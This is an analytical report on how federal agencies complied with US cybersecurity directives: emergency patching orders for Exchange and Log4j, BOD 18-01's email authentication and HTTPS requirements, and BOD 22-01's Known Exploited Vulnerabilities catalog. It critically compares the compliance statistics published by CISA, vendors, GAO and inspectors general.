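On March 31, CISA ordered a second round of checks. Agencies had "successfully responded" to the first order, but some compromises might have gone unnoticed, and Microsoft had since developed better detection tools. Agencies had until April 5 to run two of these tools, and then had to repeat one of the scans weekly for four weeks.

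Agencies had until June 28 to harden the servers by putting a firewall in front of each one, removing unsupported software, reducing the servers' privileges and keeping logs for at least 180 days where feasible. They also had to install future updates within 48 hours of release, compared with the 15 days that BOD 19-02 then allowed for critical flaws.

CISA moved even faster two weeks later. On April 13, the same day Microsoft released patches for a different set of Exchange flaws, CISA ordered agencies to install them before 12:01 a.m. on April 16. Agencies had to remove any server they couldn't update in time. CISA knew of no attacks that used these flaws, but attackers can study a patch to learn what it fixes and build an exploit. By comparison, DHS took four weeks in 2016 to turn its own report on network devices into an order.

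### Waiting for suppliers: Log4j and F5

An agency can patch or unplug an Exchange server once it knows where the server is. Log4j was harder to find because developers build it into other programs, often without the customer's knowledge. After researchers disclosed a serious Log4j flaw in December 2021, agencies had to search for affected applications and then, for commercial products, wait for each supplier to issue an update.

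ED 22-02 gave agencies from December 17 to December 23 to act. They had to start with systems that accept data from the internet, and to remove an application from their networks if they could not update it or otherwise reduce the risk. A separate CISA guide, *Emergency Directive 22-02*, listed measures it described as temporary for cases where no update was possible.

CISA was pleased with agencies' response to the Log4j flaw. An official said the flaw had not led to the compromise of any federal civilian network, according to Potomac Officers Club's *CISA Pleased With Agencies' Urgent Response to Log4j Vulnerability* (2021). This is encouraging, but it covers only break-ins known within weeks of the disclosure, and the SolarWinds attackers had gone unnoticed for more than a year. The statement also does not show how many applications agencies had found or fixed.

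Cloud services add another gap, because an agency cannot inspect or unplug equipment that belongs to its provider. In October 2025, CISA issued ED 26-01 on devices made by F5, which sells equipment for managing network traffic. Cloud providers had to give their federal customers a response. In *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025), FedRAMP, the program that vets cloud services for government use, told agencies to assume that a provider was unaffected if it had not responded. That rule saves agencies from having to follow up with every provider, but it treats a provider that missed the message the same as one that checked and found nothing.

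### Closing old orders

In January 2026, CISA retired ten emergency directives issued between 2019 and 2024, the most it had ever closed at once. CISA said the directives had achieved their purpose, according to HSToday's *CISA Retires Ten Emergency Directives* (2026).

The closures are weak evidence of how long repairs took. Only ED 19-01 dates from before the end of November 2019, so the oldest of the ten had probably stayed open for about seven years, long after its threat had stopped being urgent. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Closes Ten Emergency Directives After Federal Cyber Reviews* reported that CISA closed the orders either because agencies had carried them out or because BOD 22-01, the directive on known exploited vulnerabilities, already covered the same actions. An order in the second group could close while some agencies still had work to do, because BOD 22-01 now required that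 work. BOD 22-01 was revoked five months after the closures.

### Back to the firewalls: BOD 26-02

Nearly ten years after BOD 16-02, agencies still had network devices that their manufacturers no longer supported. On February 5, 2026, CISA issued BOD 26-02, which covers such devices at the edge of agencies' networks, including firewalls, routers, switches, wireless access points and load balancers. State-backed attackers use unsupported devices to enter networks, stay there and steal data, according to a fact sheet that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center published with the order.

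BOD 26-02 allows far more time than the 45 days of 2016:

- **Immediately:** update any device that is running unsupported software if a supported version exists, unless the update would disrupt a critical function.
- **By May 2026:** find every device that appears on CISA's list of unsupported models and report it.
- **By February and August 2027:** meet the later deadlines in a program that ends with the removal of unsupported devices and their replacement with supported ones.

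GuidePoint Security's *What is CISA BOD 26-02?* lists the directive's dates, and GovCIO's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable Edge Devices* describes a 24-month schedule, which would end in February 2028. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Shifts Federal Cyber Security Landscape with Sweeping Mandate* notes that the order also covers network hardware managed by contractors and services they host for agencies. Agencies may therefore have to renegotiate contracts as well as buy equipment.

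Only the immediate updates and the inventory had fallen due by early December 2026, so it is too soon to judge the replacements. As a rough guide, if agencies again need the 25 months they took under the earlier order, they will finish in March 2028, about seven months after the August 2027 deadline. They could do better this time because they have a list of models and enough notice to budget for the purchases. But in 2016 they could fix about half of the devices by patching or upgrading software, which won't work for devices that can't run supported software.

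## Email authentication and HTTPS: BOD 18-01

DHS issued BOD 18-01 on October 16, 2017, to make government email harder to forge and government websites harder to spy on or impersonate. Agencies could do most of the work by changing settings instead of buying equipment, but between a quarter and a half of federal domains missed the one-year deadline for the main email requirement. Nineteen months after the directive, in May 2019, only 6 of the 83 agencies in GAO's analysis met every requirement.

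### How a forged email is stopped

Email has no built-in check that a message comes from the address it displays, so anyone with a mail server can put a government address in the "From" line. The guide published with CISA's *BOD 18-01* explains three standards that together let the receiving server detect the forgery. All three rely on records that each agency publishes in the domain name system (DNS), where any mail server can look them up.

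- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework) is a list of the servers that may send the agency's email. The receiving server checks whether the sender's numerical address is on it.
- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail) is a digital signature on each message. The receiving server checks it with a public key from the agency's DNS records.
- **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) ties those checks to the address that the reader sees, and states what the agency wants done with messages that fail.

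Without DMARC, SPF and DKIM do not stop a forger from showing the reader an agency's address. SPF checks the domain on the message's "envelope", routing information that the reader normally doesn't see, so a forger can pass the check by putting their own domain there. DKIM verifies only the domain named in the signature. Under DMARC, a message passes only if at least one of the two checks succeeds for a domain that matches the visible "From" address. By default, a subdomain counts as a match for its parent.

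Suppose a forger rents a server and sends out fake tax notices from an address at *agency.gov*.

1. The receiving server looks up the records for *agency.gov*.
2. The rented server is not on the SPF list, and the message has no valid signature from *agency.gov*, so it fails both checks.
3. The receiving server reads the agency's DMARC policy. With "none", it delivers the message as usual. With "quarantine", it puts the message in the junk folder, where the reader might still open it. With "reject", it refuses the message.

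Under any policy, participating email providers send the agency a summary, usually daily, of which servers have been sending mail using its domain. These reports are the only benefit of a policy of "none".

DMARC works only if the receiving server applies it. Davis reports in *Only Two-Thirds of Federal Domains Meet Email Security Deadline* that more than 80 percent of commercial inboxes did in 2018. BOD 18-01 recommended, but did not require, that agencies apply DMARC to their own incoming mail. DMARC also can't stop a forger from registering a similar-looking domain and sending mail from it.

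To limit eavesdropping, the directive also required mail servers to offer STARTTLS, which lets the sending server encrypt a message in transit. STARTTLS does not force the sender to encrypt, so it protects better against someone who only listens to the connection than against someone who can tamper with it.

### Why "reject" can block real mail

An executive of the email security company Agari said in eWeek's *US Government Enforces DMARC Email Security Reject Policies* that a "none" policy takes about five minutes to set up. Moving to "reject" is much harder because the policy also applies to genuine messages that fail the checks. Agencies use outside companies to send payroll notices, invoices and alerts in their name. If an agency has overlooked one of these companies, receiving servers will refuse the mail that company sends.

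Genuine mail can also fail authentication after it leaves the agency. When someone's old account forwards a message to a new one, the forwarding server is usually not on the agency's SPF list. A mailing list may add a footer or change the subject line, so that the DKIM signature no longer matches the message.

A year before the deadline, 12.4 percent of email from .gov domains was unauthorized, according to Proofpoint's *Federal DMARC Adoption Rates Increase Significantly to Address BOD 18-01 Deadline* (2018). That figure presumably includes both forgeries and mail from legitimate senders that agencies had not yet listed. An agency had to tell the two apart before it could safely block unauthorized mail.

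CISA therefore advised agencies to start with "none", use the reports to find their legitimate senders, and tighten the policy gradually. Its guide reproduced a 13-step schedule from Google that starts with monitoring, then applies "quarantine" to 1, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 percent of failing messages, and then does the same with "reject". At two weeks a step, the full schedule takes half a year.

The DMARC standard has since become more cautious than the directive. *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) reports that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards, issued a new version of DMARC without the percentage setting in May 2026. The new core standard, RFC 9989, discourages "reject" for organizations whose staff may write to mailing lists. These must include many federal agencies, but BOD 18-01 made no exception for them.

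### HTTPS and the policy of 2015

The web requirements in BOD 18-01 repeated an order agencies had received two years earlier. In June 2015, the federal chief information officer required every public federal website to use only secure connections (Scott, *Policy to Require Secure Connections across Federal Websites and Web Services*, 2015). His announcement, *HTTPS Everywhere for Government* (2015), gave the deadline as December 31, 2016.

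The policy combined HTTPS with HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS). HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website and lets the browser check that it has reached the real site. But a browser may still try an unencrypted connection first, and an attacker on the same network could then send the visitor to a fake site. HSTS addresses this by making the browser use only HTTPS for future connections to the site, for at least a year under the federal policy. It also stops users from clicking past warnings about the site's certificate.

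The browser receives this instruction only after it reaches the site, so the first visit remains exposed. Browser makers therefore build in a list of sites that always require HTTPS, as *HSTS Preloading is Ineffective as a Long-Term, Wide-Scale MITM-Prevention Solution* (2019) explains. Adding a domain to the list, or "preloading" it, also covers every subdomain, so an agency doesn't have to configure each one. This includes internal sites, and major browsers can no longer open any that lack HTTPS, according to the federal *Compliance Guide*.

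The 2015 policy had a substantial effect. Of about 1,000 parent .gov domains in the executive branch, the share using HTTPS rose from around 30 to around 75 percent in 18 months, and the share with HSTS rose from 2 to 43 percent. These figures come from *Tracking the U.S. government's progress on moving to HTTPS* (2017) by 18F, a digital services team in the General Services Administration (GSA). The rise was sharp in the final month, especially for HSTS. The shares were lower when 18F included about 26,000 subdomains, many of them abandoned or test sites. No agency had a complete list of the government's subdomains, and most large agencies lacked a complete list of their own.

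18F argued that the policy was essential, because the million most popular websites used HTTPS in October 2016 only about as much as agencies had in 2015. This comparison is good evidence that agencies did more than follow a general trend. It doesn't show how much of their progress was due to the policy itself, since GSA and DHS also advised agencies, scanned their sites and sent them reports.

A quarter of parent domains had missed the earlier deadline, so BOD 18-01 set a new one. DHS also issued the directive because, according to its scans, the web requirements would fix seven of the ten most common vulnerabilities on agencies' networks.

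| Time allowed | Email | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days (January 15, 2018) | Offer STARTTLS; publish SPF and DMARC records, with a policy of at least "none" | |
| 120 days (February 13, 2018) | Switch off old encryption: SSLv2, SSLv3, RC4 and 3DES | Use only HTTPS, with HSTS; switch off the same old encryption; list the domains that can be preloaded |
| One year (October 16, 2018) | Set DMARC to "reject" | |

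Agencies also had 30 days to send DHS a plan. From the 60th day, they had to report their progress monthly until they finished.

### A year of DMARC

About 20 percent of federal domains had a DMARC record when DHS issued the order, but most of those records used a policy of "none". The email security company Valimail found that only 51 of 1,315 domains, or 4 percent, were fully protected (MeriTalk, 2018). A DHS official later put the starting point at 8 percent.

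At the first deadline, in January 2018, Valimail found DMARC records on 698 federal domains, or 53 percent, and 589 of those records were valid. A month later, 848 domains had records. According to i360Gov's *45 Percent of Federal Email Domains Miss Security Deadline*, 85 percent of the domains at DHS, which issued the order, missed the January deadline.

The share of domains with "reject" grew more slowly at first. Proofpoint put it at about 15 percent in January, and Valimail at about 31 percent in June. Global Cyber Alliance's *All Federal Agencies Have Less Than 90 Days To Secure .Gov Email* (2018) reported 47 percent by mid-July, and Agari (2018) reported 64 percent in September. These organizations used different lists of domains, so the figures show only the rough pace. Most of the progress came in the second half of the year, which would fit with agencies having to spend months reading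 reports first.

In July, a DHS official said that 87 percent of federal domains had a DMARC record, but Valimail and Proofpoint found records on only about 75 percent in October. DHS's figure may have been higher because it left out domains that agencies no longer used.

### Rival counts at the deadline

Four organizations published counts around October 16, ranging from 50 to 74 percent. The later Valimail figure comes from *Federal compliance with email authentication directive continues to grow* (2018), and the 74 percent figure comes from Agari's *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption* (2018).

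| Counter | Date | Domains | Test | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valimail | Published October 9 | 1,315 | "Reject" | 50% |
| Valimail | Mid-October | 1,315 | "Reject" | 57% |
| Proofpoint | October 16 | 1,311 | "Reject" and SPF | 60.5% |
| Global Cyber Alliance | October 15 | All federal domains | Full DMARC protection | 67% |
| Agari | October 15 | 1,144 | "Reject" | 74% |

Valimail (2018) counted 655 compliant domains in its first report and about 750 in its update because agencies brought almost 100 more domains into compliance in the last days before the deadline.

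The definition of compliance made little difference to Proofpoint's figure. Proofpoint also required a domain to have SPF, as the directive did. Without that condition, the figure would have been 62 percent.

The choice of domains mattered more. The Global Cyber Alliance scanned all federal domains, including some belonging to Congress, which DHS cannot give orders to, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Global Cyber Alliance finds broad implementation of DMARC security system*. Agari used a shorter list of executive-branch domains, but 65 of them belonged to the Defense Department and intelligence agencies. These 65 were largely exempt from the directive, and none had a DMARC policy of "reject". Without them, Agari's figure rises to 79 percent.

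Agari found more compliant domains than Valimail, 851 against about 750, so its shorter list can't fully explain its higher share. Either Agari's list included at least 100 compliant domains that Valimail's did not, or the two companies judged some of the same domains differently. Valimail counted valid records separately in January, which suggests that it checked for configuration errors. Those checks could account for part of the gap.

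Valimail, Proofpoint and Agari all sold DMARC services, so they had a commercial interest in showing that agencies still needed help. The Global Cyber Alliance, an advocacy group, gave away DMARC setup tools but also worked on a study with Agari, according to Axios' *Many government agencies miss email security deadline*. The three companies' counts differ too much to suggest a shared slant. Valimail's statement that all its federal customers met the deadline, in a median of three weeks, deserves more caution because those agencies had chosen to pay for help and may have started with simpler email systems.

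All these counts gave an unused domain the same weight as one that sends millions of messages. Valimail found that agencies did not use 63 percent of the compliant domains for email. Setting such domains to "reject" is easy because they have no genuine mail to block. It is still useful, since a forger can use any domain that looks official. By contrast, 90 percent of the 278 domains that Agari found with no record or only a "none" policy did send email.

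If Valimail's 63 percent also held for Agari's 851 compliant domains, about 95 percent of unused domains had "reject", compared with about 56 percent of domains that sent email. This estimate is rough because it mixes two companies' data, and the exempt defense domains probably lower the 56 percent figure. Even so, agencies had done much less of the difficult work than the headline counts suggest.

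Of the 57 agencies on Agari's list that had no DMARC record or had not moved beyond "none", most had only one or two domains. The Marine Mammal Commission and the Barry M. Goldwater Scholarship Foundation, for example, each had a single domain and no record. Agencies that small may have had nobody who knew how to set up DMARC. Some large agencies did very well. The Federal Trade Commission and the Office of Personnel Management, for example, had "reject" on all 23 of their domains, and DHS, after a poor start, had reached 28 of 31.

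The Department of Commerce had finished 25 of its 52 domains, and the Executive Office of the President 9 of 25. Earlier, in April, only one of the Executive Office's 26 domains had full protection and 18 had no DMARC, according to HSToday's *Most White House Email Domains Have Not Fully Implemented DMARC*.

### Six agencies out of 83

GAO used DHS's scans of email and web settings to measure compliance by domain and by agency. By May 2019, agencies had met each individual requirement on about 83 to 99 percent of their domains. But only 3 of 83 agencies had met every requirement on every domain in March 2018, and only 6 had done so in October 2018 and in May 2019. Some of that gap arises because missing one requirement on one domain is enough to exclude an agency from the second count.

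In February 2018, DHS reported that "over two-thirds of agencies" were in full compliance, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *White House lags in implementing DHS-mandated email security system*. GAO's figure for the following month was 4 percent. DHS may have counted only the requirements due in January, or relied on agencies' monthly reports, but neither would justify calling two-thirds of agencies fully compliant.

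The number of fully compliant agencies stayed at six between October 2018 and May 2019 because three of the original six lost full compliance and three others reached it. GAO explained that agencies keep adding websites and services, and if DHS scans a new one that lacks the right settings, the whole agency falls out of compliance. To stay fully compliant, an agency has to build the requirements into its setup of every new system. Preloading does this for HTTPS, and the .gov registry began to preload new federal domains automatically in 2017. The directive had no equivalent for the old encryption methods, which administrators had to switch off on each server.

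### A cipher that agencies could not switch off

One of those methods was 3DES, which encrypts data by applying an older cipher, DES, three times. 3DES is weaker than the modern standard, and in 2017 NIST urged everyone to stop using it as soon as possible. BOD 18-01 gave agencies 120 days to disable it on their mail and web servers.

More than 50 agencies could not disable the 3DES cipher for email because their vendors did not let customers turn it off. DHS began negotiating with the vendors after several agencies complained. On September 20, 2018, seven months after the deadline, DHS granted a temporary exception. One vendor started to retire 3DES in February 2019 but gave no firm end date. At the end of April, the problem still affected 7 of the 12 agencies in GAO's sample. By June, another vendor had released a tool that let agencies disable the cipher themselves.

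DHS could probably have discovered this before setting the deadline by consulting GSA about vendors, since a few large ones evidently supplied many of the agencies. It could then have started pressing the vendors months sooner and given agencies a date they could meet, although earlier consultation would not have made the vendors act faster.

But 3DES explains only part of the poor scores. If it affected 50 to 55 of the 83 agencies in GAO's analysis, about 30 didn't have that problem, and at most 6 of those had a perfect score at any of the three scans. Officials told GAO that many agencies also struggled with the complexity of DMARC.

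Some web devices used HTTPS but could not send the HSTS header, and agencies asked whether DHS would treat those findings as false positives. CISA refused because visitors were still at risk. It advised agencies to add the domain to the HSTS preload list or press the manufacturer for an update.

### What two inspectors general found

At the National Archives, DHS's scans of June 9, 2018, showed 94 percent compliance for websites and 73 percent for email. The agency's inspector general concluded that neither figure was reliable because both left out systems run by outside companies (Springs (2018), in *NARA's Compliance with Binding Operational Directive 18-01*). Several of the omitted websites collected personal or proprietary information. The Archives' progress reports to DHS repeated the results of DHS's own scans, so they added no information about the systems the scans missed.

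The Archives' technology staff knew of two vendors that sent email on the agency's behalf, but Springs found others. One ran the system that emails employees when the agency activates its emergency plan. By mid-October, Agari found a DMARC policy of "reject" on 21 of the Archives' 22 domains. If the staff had not authorized the emergency system's vendor by then, and its messages used an Archives address, receiving servers could have blocked the notices.

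The Interior Department's inspector general found that 92 percent of the department websites it tested were compliant, close to the 94 percent on GSA's public dashboard. It also found 357 public websites missing from the dashboard, because GSA's tool could not test sites reached through a numerical address or an unusual port. Only 48 percent of those complied, and the department had no inventory of its public websites, according to the inspector general's *The Department of the Interior Generally Complied with Email and Web Security*.

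Interior had met the DMARC requirements then in force on 134 of 144 domains, but its main email service, which every employee used, did not meet the encryption requirements. That failure would have only slightly lowered a compliance rate based on the number of domains or systems.

Interior's unlisted websites may have had low compliance because old and forgotten sites are more likely to have outdated settings. Public scores may also have motivated staff to fix the listed ones. The inspector general noted that the department actively fixed problems that appeared on the dashboard. Either way, scores for systems that scanners can see probably overstate compliance among the rest.

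### The latest figures

As of February 2018, the month of the directive's web deadline, GSA found that 51 percent of all federal websites had completed the move to HTTPS (Robinson, 2018, *Urban vs. rural divide in HTTPS implementation for hospital websites in Illinois*). 18F's figure for the end of 2016 was higher, at 75 percent, probably because it covered only parent domains.

The most recent official summary is *The Federal Government's Web Presence*, an undated page from the Biden administration, which ended in January 2025. It reported that 86 percent of the public websites scanned met both of its measures for secure connections. The share was 98 percent for the 50 most visited sites and 85 percent for the rest. Those 50 sites receive nearly 80 percent of page views among the sites that report their traffic, so most visits were well protected. The page counted 6,805 public websites.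 If the scans reached nearly all of them, about 950 fell short roughly eight years after the 2016 deadline.

A newer summary is unlikely to appear in the same place, because a notice on the government's IT Dashboard announced the retirement of the federal website metrics as of January 2026. GSA still scans about 26,000 federal websites every day, according to *Understanding the Site Scanning program*, and publishes the raw results, which an outside researcher could use to calculate a current figure.

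No official government-wide DMARC count appears to have followed GAO's. PowerDMARC's *United States DMARC & MTA-STS Adoption Report 2026* (2026) found a "reject" policy on 80.1 percent of the government domains it checked. PowerDMARC sells DMARC services and did not publish its list of domains. Its whole sample was a little over 900 domains across eight sectors, so the government part must have been small. Valimail's *The State of DMARC in 2026* (2026) found no valid DMARC record on nearly 22 percent of US government domains, but that figure includes states, cities and courts, which the directive does not cover.

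*The Coverage Gap* (2026), a study of Chile's cybersecurity rules, gives much higher figures for DMARC adoption among the agencies under BOD 18-01. It reports over 91 percent within 18 months and eventually over 99 percent, but cites no measurement for either. The 91 percent figure is plausible if it counts domains with any DMARC record, since DHS had already reported 87 percent in July 2018. The 99 percent figure would be remarkable if it counts only domains set to "reject", and the PowerDMARC sample does not support it.

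## The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog: BOD 22-01

On November 3, 2021, CISA issued BOD 22-01, which required agencies to fix flaws that attackers had already used, whatever their severity scores. CISA lists these flaws in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, with a due date for each. Unlike BOD 19-02, it covered all of an agency's software and hardware, including laptops and internal servers. According to CISA, agencies' exposure to listed flaws fell sharply over the next two years. CISA did not publish the share of these flaws that agencies fixed on time. Auditors found thousands of overdue flaws at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the Interior Department.

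### From severity to exploitation

Severity alone is a poor way to decide which flaws to fix first, because so many are severe. Security Magazine cited CISA's count of 10,342 new critical and high-severity flaws, an average of 28 a day. Attackers had publicly exploited fewer than 4 percent of all known flaws, according to CISA's *BOD 22-01*. Flaws with lower scores can also be dangerous, because attackers can use one to get into a system and others to take control of it.

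The catalog gave agencies a much shorter list than severity scores did. In July 2022, it had 787 flaws, while more than 56,000 known flaws had critical or high scores, according to CISA. The deadlines in BOD 19-02 still applied.

CISA adds a flaw to the catalog when it meets three conditions:

- It has a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a flaw.
- There is reliable evidence that someone has used it, or tried to use it, in a real attack. Scanning the internet for vulnerable systems doesn't count.
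- There is a clear remedy, usually a patch from the manufacturer.

Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley explain in *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000* that each condition can delay a listing. A newly discovered flaw may not have a CVE number yet. Skilled attackers leave few traces, so analysts may have only rumors to go on. If they can't find a remedy, they have to press the manufacturer for one, which can take days.

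The first list had about 290 flaws, roughly 200 of them from 2017 to 2020 and 90 from 2021. CISA added hundreds more over the following months before the pace slowed. The security company Cyble counted 187 additions in 2023, 185 in 2024 and 245 in 2025, which brought the total to 1,484. Even in 2025, agencies had to check for an average of fewer than five new flaws a week, although a single flaw could affect thousands of their machines.

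### Which deadline applied

By default, the directive gave agencies two weeks to fix a flaw with a CVE number from 2021 or later, and six months to fix an older one. For the first list, the due dates were November 17, 2021, and May 3, 2022.

Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, all CISA officials, later described the deadlines as 15 days for internet-facing flaws and 25 days for all others. The text of the directive makes no such distinction. In *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, a study for the security-rating company Bitsight, Edwards (2024) found that CISA switched from the original defaults to mainly three-week deadlines in early 2022, with occasional deadlines of one week or six months. Flaws with one-week deadlines were nearly twice as likely as the rest to have been used in ransomware attacks.

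The directive required agencies to meet the due dates in the catalog. The discrepancy still affects how compliance is judged, because an agency that fixed an internet-facing flaw on day 18 would have met a three-week due date but missed the 15-day limit that CISA's officials described.

CISA granted no waivers, and an agency that could not fix a flaw in time had to remove the affected system from its network or isolate it.

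### How agencies reported

At first, agencies could report progress every quarter through CyberScope, an online system for security reports, or through the CDM dashboards. From October 2022, those that had not moved to the dashboards had to report every two weeks. Automatic reporting spread slowly. DHS's target in *FY22-23 Priority Goals* was for only half of agencies to meet the requirement by September 2023.

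They beat that target early, reaching 55 percent in the second quarter of fiscal 2023, up from 45 percent the quarter before. Federal News Network reported that CISA expected the share to rise as high as 85 percent but perhaps never get close to 100, partly because CISA could not change agencies' tools itself.

Agencies did better at writing procedures. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Beating Targets for Agency Automated CDM Reporting*, 94 percent had developed internal patching procedures "by the specified timeline", up from 93 percent a quarter earlier. But the directive's deadline for those procedures was January 2, 2022. An on-time share should not rise a year after the deadline, so CISA was probably counting some agencies that had finished late.

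### CISA's results for 2023

In *Evaluating Federal Cybersecurity Governance*, Goldstein (2023) told a House subcommittee in October 2023 that agencies had fixed more than 12 million findings since November 2021, over 7 million of them in 2023. A finding is presumably one listed flaw on one machine, since the catalog had only about 1,000 flaws at the time. The total shows that agencies patched a great deal, but not how quickly they did it or how much remained. Some of this patching would have happened without a directive. The catalog includes flaws in Chrome, for example, and browsers often update themselves. The higher count in 2023 may also reflect better data, because more agencies had begun to report automatically.

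The share of listed flaws that stayed exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72 percent. CISA didn't publish the share before or after. It could have fallen from 50 percent to 14, which would leave one flaw in seven still open after 45 days, or from 5 percent to 1.4. The 45-day threshold is also much longer than the usual deadline of two or three weeks. An agency that cut all its repair times from 60 days to 40 would reduce its share from 100 percent to zero and still miss every such deadline.

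The same measure fell 31 percent for state, local, tribal and territorial governments and operators of critical infrastructure. These organizations had signed up for CISA's scans, but the directive didn't require them to patch. They may have started from a different level than federal agencies, so the directive may not explain the whole gap.

CISA also reported that listed flaws were fixed an average of 9 days faster than other flaws, and 36 days faster if internet-facing. It didn't give the averages, although it must have calculated them to find the differences. Goldstein told the subcommittee that CISA was measuring the mean time to fix flaws, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Cyber Subcommittee Examines Current CISA, ONCD Cybersecurity Governance Effectiveness* (2023).

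Since a repair can't take less than zero days, the 36-day difference means that the flaws CISA used for comparison took more than 36 days to fix on average. If CISA used the same comparison group for the 9-day figure, listed flaws as a whole took more than 27 days on average, longer than the usual deadline. Most repairs could still have been on time if a few very late ones raised the average. Listed flaws tend to be more severe than others, so agencies might have fixed them sooner even without the catalog.

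The best evidence of improvement is that agencies' exposure to listed flaws reachable from the internet fell 79 percent between fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2023. CISA measured this with its own scans, not agencies' reports, and the exposure fell even though the catalog grew. But the starting level was probably unusually high, because CISA added hundreds of flaws to the catalog in fiscal 2022, many of them years old. The figure also doesn't show how long each flaw stayed open, and it leaves out the internal systems for which BOD 22-01 set deadlines.

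### Bitsight's view from outside

In 2023, Bitsight scanned the internet-facing systems of 1.4 million organizations worldwide and found at least one listed flaw at 35 percent of them. Edwards estimated that organizations took a median of 174 days to fix listed flaws and 621 days to fix other flaws.

Severity accounts for part of that gap, since about 60 percent of the listed flaws in the study were critical, compared with 30 percent of the unlisted ones. Among critical flaws alone, organizations fixed the listed ones 2.6 times as fast. Among medium-severity flaws, listing made almost no difference.

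Organizations fixed only 40 percent of listed flaws by CISA's deadline. On average, federal agencies were 63 percent more likely than other organizations to fix a flaw on time, a difference of about 15 percentage points. Because these two figures are averages over many kinds of flaws, they imply only approximate on-time rates of 39 percent for agencies and 24 percent for other organizations. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, Edwards gives exact rates of 53.6 percent for federal agencies and 34.2 percent for everyone else.

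The overall figure of 40 percent is well above the implied 24 percent for other organizations, probably because it gives more weight to common flaws, which organizations were more likely to fix on time.

Bitsight's median of 174 days is far longer than the 6 to 16 days that GAO found for critical flaws under BOD 15-01. One reason is that most of Bitsight's organizations were not required to meet a deadline, but the method of counting matters too. Edwards measured the time between Bitsight's first and last sightings of a flaw at an organization. If an organization patches 99 servers in 5 days but takes 174 days to patch the hundredth, the median repair time is 5 days when counted by server, as it would be with CISA's scans, but the repair time is 174 days when counted by organization.

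Edwards also used survival analysis, which accounts for flaws that are still open. GAO's medians left those out. Bitsight could detect only 195 of the listed flaws, all on systems that face the internet. It detected almost none of the software on office computers, much of which updates automatically.

Another reason is that many of the flaws were old by 2023. Organizations that had patched them promptly no longer appeared in the scans, which left the slow ones. Heartbleed, a bug from 2014, is an extreme example. Organizations fixed it by CISA's deadline in only 0.44 percent of cases. Bitsight began detecting one Exchange flaw only in September 2023, and it found no organization that had fixed it on time. Edwards checked whether the date Bitsight began detecting a flaw distorted the results, and found that it mattered much less than severity or the length of the deadline.

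These problems affect each group's absolute score more than the comparison between federal agencies and other organizations, because Bitsight measured both groups in the same way. Agencies' size may explain part of their lead, since Edwards found that organizations with more employees fixed listed flaws faster.

### Overdue flaws at the IRS

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration audited the IRS's compliance with BOD 22-01 and published the results in *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities That Remain Unremediated Could Put the IRS Network* (2023). Between September and December 2022, the IRS had from 494 to 5,976 overdue findings, depending on the month. Some had been open since the day CISA issued the directive.

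TIGTA could not work out what share of flaws the IRS had fixed on time, because the dates in the IRS's database were unreliable. Scanners detect a flaw by its signature, and when that signature changes, a flaw the IRS has already fixed can show up as open again. IRS managers estimated that signatures change for 75 percent of flaws, though not every change affects the IRS's machines. The database also had no accurate due dates, and staff who updated it by hand had missed 14 of the catalog's more than 800 flaws.

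Until January 2023, the IRS sent its figures to the Treasury in a monthly spreadsheet, and the Treasury reported to CISA. The federal dashboard then replaced most of this reporting, but it could not automatically receive information about what the IRS was doing to limit the risk from unfixed flaws, so staff kept using the spreadsheets for that.

According to the audit, the Treasury twice asked the IRS to take vulnerable machines off its network, 1,001 in all, and the IRS isolated 974 of them within four business days. The other 27 stayed connected, although the IRS did not need them for the tax filing season.

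In other cases, managers kept machines online because the machines needed a connection to receive updates, or because isolating them would have delayed the repair. These were real difficulties, though the IRS could in principle have restricted what the machines connected to. By April 2023, it was testing a way to isolate vulnerable servers until staff had fixed them.

For systems it considered essential, the IRS sometimes filed a plan to fix the flaw later or formally accepted the risk. CISA told TIGTA that neither step complied with the directive while the vulnerable system was still running.

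### Overdue flaws at Interior

The Interior Department's inspector general (DOI OIG) used scan data from July 2023 in *The U.S. Department of the Interior Information Systems at Increased Risk* (2025). Interior then had 9,384 findings at least 30 days overdue, or about one for every 21 devices. Nearly half, 4,634, were at least a year overdue. The count excluded findings that had been on the network for 15 days or less, so that a newly connected computer with old software would not immediately count as a failure.

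The number at least a year overdue had been only 411 in July 2022, and the inspector general presented the eleven-fold rise as a sign of a growing problem. Most of the rise was probably due to the catalog's newness. CISA created it in November 2021, so the only flaws that could have been a year overdue in July 2022 were those from earlier emergency directives, for which CISA had kept the original due dates. By July 2023, the count could include any flaw that had been due by July 2022, including the large group of older flaws with a May 2022 deadline. The total would have risen even if Interior had patched at a constant rate. The 2023 count does show that thousands of flaws remained open at least a year after their deadlines.

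Some of Interior's bureaus did much better than others.

| Bureau or office | Share of Interior's devices | Share of findings at least a year overdue |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Land Management | 19% | 50% |
| Bureau of Reclamation | 9% | 15% |
| Office of the Secretary | 5% | 10% |
| National Park Service | 27% | 8% |
| Geological Survey | 15% | 4% |
| Fish and Wildlife Service | 12% | 1% |

The Bureau of Land Management had roughly 30 times as many of these findings per device as the Fish and Wildlife Service, and blamed "priorities and lack of resources". The Bureau of Reclamation believed it had retired many of the affected machines, but they were still on the network. In the Office of the Secretary, staff were unsure which machines were theirs and which belonged to the department's chief information officer. The three bureaus with relatively few overdue findings had all added scanning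 tools beyond those the department required.

Interior's dashboards showed which flaws were open but not for how long, so bureaus did not consider age when deciding what to fix first. The chief information officer's staff informally told bureaus about their five most serious listed flaws and had no formal process for tracking overdue ones. As at the IRS, some officials had accepted the risk of leaving flaws open, which the directive did not allow.

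### Government-wide figures since 2023

CISA had to send a yearly report on compliance with BOD 22-01 to the Secretary of Homeland Security, OMB and the National Cyber Director. It does not appear to have published these reports or any update to its 2023 results for federal agencies.

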